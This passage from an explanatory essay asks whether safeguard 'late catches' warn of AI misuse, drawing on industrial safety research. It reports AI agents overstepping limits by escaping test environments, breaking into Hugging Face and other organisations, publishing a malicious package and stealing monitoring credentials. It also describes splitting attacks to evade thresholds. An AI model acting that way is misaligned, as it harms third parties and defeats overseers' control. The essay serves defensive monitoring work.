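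The survey also defines an *uninvestigated rate*, the fraction of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. It is worth tracking alongside late catches. If it rises, the operator has more alerts than its staff can handle and should raise thresholds or hire people.

Teams often deal with a noisy alarm by adding an exception for whatever set it off. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, found that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each one is a small gap an attacker might exploit, so it should have an owner and an expiry date.

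### An intrusion in which nobody got the call

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents ran code through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later analysed more than 17,000 recorded events.

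Hugging Face's detection had partly worked. SANS published an account of the affected company's debrief that doesn't name the company but matches this intrusion. According to SANS, the alerts came in at the wrong severity over a weekend and nobody on call was paged. The early probing was also hard to grade because, SANS reports, it consisted of low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

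That change helps only if the signal gets a high severity rating. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which published a post-mortem with help from the response team, recommends detection that connects activity across agents, accounts and systems instead of judging each alert separately. CUSUM applies the same idea to a single count by reacting to a series of events that would each be too small to matter alone.

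Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI alerted on-call staff on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents began using stolen Hugging Face credentials 13 days later. OpenAI writes in its own account, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), that in hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

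Such decisions are harder than they look in hindsight, but the operator can settle part of them in advance. For example, the operator could require that an agent stay paused until the responder can explain what it was doing, so that the test stops by default when the responder is uncertain.

The agents also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alarm. An attacker with such credentials might be able to silence the alarm, so the alerting system should run on accounts that the monitored system can't reach.

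### Investigating a late catch

In the invented example from the start, a user asked a coding assistant to help with a "test script" that would have broken into a login page. The input classifier scored the request at 0.42, the probe scored it at 0.71 against a threshold of 0.75, and the output classifier cut off the reply. If the assistant had no tools in that session, the output classifier was the last layer.

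The investigator first saves the conversation, the scores and the settings number before routine deletion removes them, then replays the attempt in an isolated copy of the system with the same settings. Blocking is turned off during the replay so that every layer evaluates the attempt. One replay isn't enough, because the model's reply varies. Suppose that in 20 runs the probe's score passes its threshold six times, the output classifier catches the script 18 times, and both miss it once. The original block was then partly luck, and an attacker who sent the same prompt 20 times could expect to succeed about once.

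Next, the investigator finds out **why each earlier layer let the attack through**. A layer may never have run, or an exception may have applied. It may have lacked the evidence, like an input classifier that sees only a harmless-looking first message. Or it may have had the evidence but scored the attack low or just under the threshold. Each cause needs a different repair, so retraining a classifier won't help if it was switched off.

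The search of past logs is probably the most valuable step, because it can reveal that an attack similar to the one caught late has already succeeded. The search has to include requests that the system allowed, and it should go back at least to the last change that could have opened the gap. If it finds 31 similar requests and the output classifier passed two of them, those two may already have done harm. Someone has to review the accounts that sent them before working on the classifier.

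OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a real example on a much larger scale. OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs for the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer, one of its production safeguards, over recorded attempts from the intrusion. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, though agents that were flagged repeatedly might have tried something else.

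Lowering the probe's threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 would have caught the attempt in the invented case, but a slightly different script might score 0.69. The investigator should first count how many harmless requests score between 0.70 and 0.75, then weigh those false alarms against the option of retraining the probe on several versions of the attack.

**Another test** should follow the fix and include the original attempt, new variants that weren't used to make the fix, older attacks, and ordinary coding requests. OpenAI worked with JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. It also built a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. That tendency could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production.

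A short record is enough for most cases:

```
Attempt            request, time, account, settings version
Severity           the harm it was aimed at
Confirmed by       name, date, evidence
Replay             number of runs; how many got past every layer
Earlier layers     for each: never ran / exception / lacked evidence /
                   low score / just under threshold
Similar attempts   period searched; number blocked; number allowed
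Fix                layer changed; person responsible; new settings version
Retest             original / new variants / old attacks / harmless requests
Next check         date
```

If the repaired probe in the new settings version stops attacks that used to reach the output classifier, the normal number of late catches falls, and the operator has to set a new baseline for the alarms.

### What to tell the user

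The investigator needs to know which layer stopped the request, but the user should not be told. Research has found that layered pipelines are weaker when attackers can work on one stage at a time. According to the OpenAI report, several independent controls force an attacker to get around all of them at once. A message that names the layer weakens this defense by helping attackers work on each control separately.

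The simplest way to hide which layer blocked a request is to send the same refusal from every layer. This doesn't hide it completely, because a user who sees the output classifier cut off a reply can tell that the block came late. The operator could hold back every reply until all the checks have finished, but honest users would then have to wait too. That delay may be reasonable only for the most dangerous subjects.

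Honest users mainly need to know which policy their request seemed to break and how to appeal, so they lose little by not knowing which layer stopped it. A reference number lets support staff find the full record without showing it to the user. Determined attackers may still work out some of the pipeline's structure over time, so the layers have to hold up even against someone who knows how they fit together.

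## Whether the counts change before harm does

The sixth premise is that the number of late catches rises early enough before harm for someone to act. A *leading indicator* changes before harm occurs, while a *lagging indicator* changes only after something has gone wrong. Safety engineers borrowed both terms from economics and still disagree about what they mean. Late catches are hard to classify because they fit both descriptions.

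### The dispute over leading and lagging

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that the panel itself then recommended a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries caused by the refining process. In Hopkins's view, BP's real mistake was counting the wrong events. Most injuries at a refinery come from causes such as falls and vehicle accidents, so the injury rate is a poor measure of explosion risk.

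Hopkins found similar confusion in guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The guidance covers three kinds of measure: whether a company tests its alarms on schedule, how many alarms fail the test, and how many fail when needed. The number that fail the test is a leading indicator under the guidance's formal definition but a lagging one under its distinction between inputs and outcomes.

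Hopkins concluded that the label hardly matters. A good indicator shows how well the controls are working and is based on events frequent enough to give a rate. Failures in use are the best choice, because each one is a near miss that has already got past some of the barriers. If they are too rare to give a rate, a company should count earlier events, going back only as far as it has to. An AI operator with three late catches a year could therefore count the attacks that reach the second-to-last layer.

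Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, sorts the paper's many replies into two camps. One kept the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but defined it in different ways, and the other wanted to discuss something more useful, such as how organisations learn. Mazri thinks the distinction is badly defined because some people measure "before" and "after" from an accident, some from the failure of a barrier, and some from a change in the organisation.

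The conference paper *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that a near miss is always a lagging indicator because it is the unwanted result of a barrier failing. *An Update On the Use of Process Safety Leading Indicators* also classes events that activate a layer of protection as lagging, but describes them as a good indicator of conditions that could lead to something worse. Both can be right about a late catch, which follows the failure of the early layers but may still come before harm.

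The number of leaks and spills at the Texas City refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, the year before the explosion. But this is a single refinery that people studied because it exploded, and it doesn't show how many others had a similar rise and no disaster.

### Evidence that near misses predict accidents

The belief that near misses predict accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. He also claimed that all three had the same causes, so preventing the small events would prevent the large ones.

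Critics have attacked both claims. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio, and some fatal accidents happen without any smaller ones before them. Mazri adds that no one has shown a simple relationship of this kind for explosions and leaks, even though the petroleum industry arranges its four tiers of indicators in a triangle like Heinrich's.

The largest tests come from US mines, which must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and unplanned explosions, even if nobody is hurt. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines where someone died had reported an average of 1.76 of these near misses in the year before, compared with 0.12 at other mines.

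Much of that difference comes from size, because a mine with more workers has more of every kind of event. Each additional near miss raised the odds of a death the next year by 8%, but only by 2% after Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for injuries. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, found a 3% rise at 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, after adjusting for hours. (The two studies overlap, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.)

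An effect of 3% is real but small. The published averages imply about 175,000 mine-years of data, of which 413, or roughly one in 420, included a death. Ten additional near misses would multiply the odds of a death by $1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$, which raises the risk to about one in 315. That could help an inspector decide which mines to visit first, but it would be a poor predictor for any single mine, since more than 99% of mines with ten extra near misses would have no death the next year.

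The number of hours worked was the strongest predictor in both studies. The closest equivalent for an AI system is the amount of traffic, so a count of late catches is useful only if it predicts harm better than traffic does.

The mining results also provide little evidence about short-term warnings. Yorio and Moore tried time lags of less than a year and found no effect, because most mines had no events in most months. An AI operator would need a warning that works over days or weeks.

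Reported incidents can also rise after harm occurs, and higher counts can predict less harm. After a fatal year, a mine's reported near misses rose by 67%, probably because people had become more willing to report them. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents predicted fewer deaths, and research on construction in which reducing injuries to near zero was associated with more deaths. One explanation is that pressure to keep the numbers low leads people to hide problems. Block telemetry avoids part of this problem because software records the blocks, but the count still depends on the people who set thresholds and label blocks.

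### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

If near misses have the same causes as accidents, fixing those causes should prevent both. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, tested this *common cause hypothesis* on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Seventeen involved death or injury, 25 involved only damage, and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned the 240 incidents a total of 750 causes, using a list of 21 types such as equipment faults and poor communication.

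Only three of the 21 types (training, procedures, and errors from a lack of knowledge) differed significantly in frequency across the three levels of severity. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis, but it is weaker than that sounds, because with only 17 serious cases, even quite large differences could go undetected.

The records also varied in depth. Panels of senior managers had investigated all the fatal and injury cases, while drivers had voluntarily reported just over half of the near misses and Wright then interviewed those drivers. A difference in causes could therefore reflect who asked the questions. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf later studied Dutch trains that passed red signals and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses (*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, 2007).

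### Extrapolating from close encounters

Road-safety researchers can estimate the number of collisions at a junction before any happen. They use cameras to measure the time between one vehicle leaving a point and another reaching it, where a gap of zero is a collision. They then fit a curve to the smallest gaps and extend it to zero.

Suppose that in one year, 800 pairs of vehicles pass within 1.5 seconds of each other, 80 within one second and eight within half a second. The number falls tenfold with each half second, so extending the trend to zero gives an estimate of 0.8 collisions a year. Analysts can treat distances between aircraft similarly. The estimate may be far off if people behave differently just before they would collide, for example by braking hard in the last half second.

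The layers of an AI defence don't form a single scale. A gap in seconds is the same quantity all the way down to zero, but an input classifier and a permission check look for different things. If 1,000 attacks reach the first layer, 50 reach the second and five reach the third, those counts don't determine how many will get past the third, because that depends on how well it recognises those five.

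### Why an attacker weakens the comparison

An attacker can learn from a block and may never repeat the method that failed, whereas physical hazards such as loose rock in a mine roof don't adapt. Repairing a faulty signal prevents both near misses and accidents, but blocking one wording of a jailbreak may only lead attackers to use another.

The railway evidence includes almost nothing like a deliberate attack. Wright removed incidents that members of the public had caused, including vandalism, which is about the closest thing in the data to one. The remaining incidents were mostly staff errors and equipment faults, whose causes stay the same until someone fixes them.

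Even among accidents, minor events don't always help predict major ones. Yorio and colleagues cite a study of 23,000 serious incidents in which they did so only within the same type of hazard. An operator shouldn't expect a rise in blocked requests for phishing emails to predict a biological attack.

Attackers can also leave very little time between the warning and the harm. Suppose the last layer stops a fraction $h$ of the attacks that reach it, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing at least $c$ late catches before the first success is

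$$P = h^c$$

An alarm that needs nine late catches, like the weekly one described earlier, would often be too slow even if all nine came in the same week:

| Last layer stops | At least one late catch before the first success | At least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 13% |
| 95% | 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% |

So late catches reliably warn of a first success only if the last layer stops nearly every attack that reaches it. If the layer stops 80%, one new attack in five succeeds the first time it reaches that layer. This supports the earlier rule of investigating every late catch of an attempt at severe harm.

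The formula counts attempts, so the length of the warning depends on how often attackers try. With $h$ at 95%, an operator would see 19 late catches on average before the first success. If attackers make one such attempt a day, that is almost three weeks of warning. An automated attacker who makes one a second would succeed in about 20 seconds. For harm from attacks this fast, premise 6 is false in practice unless the system automatically responds to the first catch, for example by suspending the account.

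### Harm with no blocks at all

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its tests of hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into three organisations' real systems. The models were running without the usual misuse classifiers and monitoring because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do. They were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open.

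In the most serious intrusion, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

A chart of blocks from these tests would have been flat. The earliest intrusion dates from April, and Anthropic found all three intrusions on 24 July, the day after it started looking. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. The only defence known to have acted was PyPI's own security system, which removed the package automatically. Anthropic's block telemetry could not have included that removal.

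Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Running them only to log what they would have blocked might have helped less, because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like hacking. These runs differed in where their connections went, so a log of outgoing traffic would probably have given a much better warning. Anthropic lists live monitoring of the evaluation logs and checks on every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

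Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The cyber safeguards were again off. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe either.

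**Misuse spread over many requests** can also leave the count at zero when every safeguard is on. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes attackers who divide a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps and use each refusal to work out how to phrase the next request. If an agent has persistent memory, an attacker can also plant misleading text that the agent treats as established fact weeks later. If a harmful project takes 12 requests and each scores 0.30 against a blocking threshold of 0.80, no layer blocks anything, and the log looks the same as it would without an attack.

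Kasneci and Kasneci recommend judging the whole course of an interaction, with written rules for when a slow build-up calls for human review or a pause in the agent's actions. Their paper is an argument based on earlier research and doesn't measure how common such failures are. Anthropic's self-assessment can reveal a pattern within one conversation, but not one spread over several accounts.

**Attacks that pass every layer** leave a record that looks like ordinary use, with a low score and a "pass" from each classifier. An attacker who already has a working method, or stolen credentials that the permission check accepts, may never cause a late catch. A week without blocks could therefore mean that there were no attacks, that the safeguards were switched off, or that every attack got through. Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the log, such as the weekly test attacks described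 earlier or reports from victims.

### How layers can conceal a worsening state

Nuclear engineers have studied how a well-defended system can deteriorate unnoticed. Bakolas and Saleh (2011) argue in *Augmenting defense-in-depth with the concepts of observability and diagnosability* that several lines of defence can hide that a system has moved closer to an accident. Favarò and Saleh (2014) explain two ways this happens in *Observability-in-Depth*.

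A barrier can physically hide a growing hazard. At the Sago coal mine in West Virginia, methane built up behind the seals of an abandoned section, where nobody could measure it, and in January 2006 an explosion killed 12 miners. A barrier can also absorb the effects of a fault so well that the system's output stays normal, and operators who watch only the output don't notice the fault.

The second mechanism applies directly to AI systems. In the invented cascade whose three layers miss 5%, 10% and 20% of attacks, one attack succeeds each week out of 1,000. If the first layer deteriorates and misses 20%, four succeed. A company that learns about only a quarter of successful attacks would go from one known case a month to one a week, and could take months to be sure anything had changed. But the last layer's blocks would immediately rise from four a week to 16.

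Late catches work well as a warning when the first layer weakens but later layers still stop the attacks it misses. They can fail as a warning if the last layer weakens, because the share of catches made by later layers can then fall while breaches rise.

Favarò and Saleh describe the problem as a gap between the real level of hazard, $H(t)$, and the level that operators believe they face, $\hat H(t)$:

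$$\Delta H(t) = H(t) - \hat H(t)$$

They call their remedy *observability-in-depth*. It is meant to keep the gap small at all times, and to close it completely whenever a barrier fails, so that people have time to act. It requires monitoring the condition of every barrier, watching for new hazards and hidden faults, and understanding enough to predict where a fault could lead.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, but the control room instruments showed the valve as closed. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators reduced the emergency water supply and took about two hours and 20 minutes to realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and by then the core had partly melted.

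The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a different accident. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle saw it tip to one side and found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, one of the plant's main barriers. The plant had been running normally with only a thin inner lining, not designed for the purpose, holding back the pressure.

For an AI system, the same principle calls for several kinds of monitoring beyond a count of blocks:

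- **The condition of each layer.** The operator checks that it is running, which settings are in force, and how many known attacks it stops this week.
- **What happens past the last layer.** This includes outgoing connections, files the agent has changed and credentials it has used.
- **Combinations of faults.** Someone works out the effect of two layers being down together, as in the earlier outage example.

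The middle item would probably have exposed the intrusions during Anthropic's tests. It measures the dangerous condition directly, as the missing water gauge at Three Mile Island would have, so nobody has to infer the condition from what the defences did.

### When the count becomes a target

The count of late catches becomes less trustworthy once managers use it to judge a team. In *Lead process safety metrics*, a presentation for the chemical industry, Gyenes quotes Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

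Texas City is again the standard example. For most workers at the BP refinery, half the bonus depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured by the injury rate. That rate fell to a third of the industry average, and in 2004 BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus for it. Three people died at the site that year, but the injury rate excluded deaths. The number of leaks was rising, but it didn't affect anyone's bonus.

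Hopkins argues that failure counts are harder to distort than counts of safety activities. A manager can honestly shorten a training course to train more people, but has to lie to hide a broken valve. A team can, however, change its count of late catches without lying, through decisions that look reasonable, such as raising a threshold because customers complain about false alarms.

Suppose 100 attacks a month reach the last layer, which stops 80 and lets 20 through. After the team raises the threshold, the layer stops 60 and lets 40 through. Successful attacks have doubled, but late catches have fallen by a quarter, which looks like progress.

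Relabelling is even easier. A reviewer can decide that a doubtful block stopped a security researcher rather than an attacker, or count six attacks as one campaign. Each decision may be defensible, but together they will tend to lower the count if the team wants a low number, or raise it if the team wants credit for catching attackers.

A better detector also raises the count of late catches, so a target for fewer of them would penalize the team that installed the detector. Similarly, near-miss reports rose 67% after mine deaths, and a manager who treated that rise as a failure would discourage people from reporting.

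Hopkins recommends first finding out why a figure is bad, and advises great care before linking pay to measures that people can adjust. For late catches, an operator could also have a separate group label the blocks, keep the definitions fixed for a year at a time, and judge the team by how many test attacks its layers stop, using attacks that the team didn't choose. Writing the definitions takes work. The Baker panel needed a nine-item list to define a fire, which included soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted electrical switch.

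### A test that would settle premise 6

The mining studies suggest a method that an AI company could use. For each combination of a product and a type of harm, such as cyberattacks through a coding agent, the company would record late catches every week and look for harm in the weeks that follow. One company may have too few harmful events for a clear answer.

Analysts have to choose the indicators before anyone looks at the outcomes. With enough freedom to choose among layers, thresholds and time windows, an analyst could find some count that rose before almost any incident. The written plan should specify which blocks count, how reviewers confirm them, how to group copies, and what level sets off the alarm.

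Data on harm has to come from outside the defensive layers, because their records leave out the attacks they miss. Good sources are reports from victims and police, investigations of accounts, and human review of a random sample of the traffic the system allowed. The people who judge whether harm occurred shouldn't know what the indicator showed.

The date of an outcome should be the day the harm began. In July, Anthropic discovered an intrusion that had begun as early as April, so an alarm in June would have come before the discovery but still too late.

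A warning could count as useful if its **lead time** was between three and 31 days before the harm. Three days gives people some time to respond, and with a limit longer than 31 days, more unrelated alarms would count as warnings. Even with this window, some would count by chance. If an alarm sounded at random in 10% of weeks, the chance of at least one in any four-week window would be $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. An indicator with that alarm rate would therefore have to precede more than about a third of harmful events to do better than chance.

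**The comparison** should be with cheaper or simpler methods, each allowed the same number of alarms:

| Alternative | Why it is a fair rival |
|---|---|
| Amount of traffic | Its counterpart, hours worked, was the best predictor in the mines |
| Total blocks | Needs no labelling and no record of layers |
| Recent harm | Trouble may simply continue where it started |
| Regular red-teaming | Tests the defences directly, without waiting for attackers |

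An analyst could then fit a model like the one Yorio and colleagues used:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{harm}_{i,t}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 \log R_{i,t-1} + \beta_3 B_{i,t-1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of late catches for unit $i$ in the previous period, $R$ is the number of requests and $B$ is the total number of blocks. If $\beta_1$ is close to zero once traffic and total blocks are in the model, knowing which layer did the blocking adds little to the prediction of harm. Red-teaming results and recent harm can be added as further terms.

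If the company acts on an alarm and prevents the harm, the alarm will look false. To avoid this, the company could run the study on past records from when nobody was watching the indicator. It could also use the alarm for a random half of its products and compare the harm in each half, while still investigating every late catch of a severe attempt in both.

The main limit on testing this is the number of harmful events. Suppose a company finds 20 in a year, and late catches gave useful warning of 12 while red-teaming gave warning of nine. The 95% confidence interval for the late catches runs from 36% to 81%, so chance could easily explain the difference. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 45% one would take about 175 harmful events if the two methods succeed independently. Several companies would probably have to pool their records, using the same definitions and including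 their settings histories. They could start with frequent, less serious harm such as spam and account theft, although success there wouldn't prove that late catches can predict a rare catastrophe.
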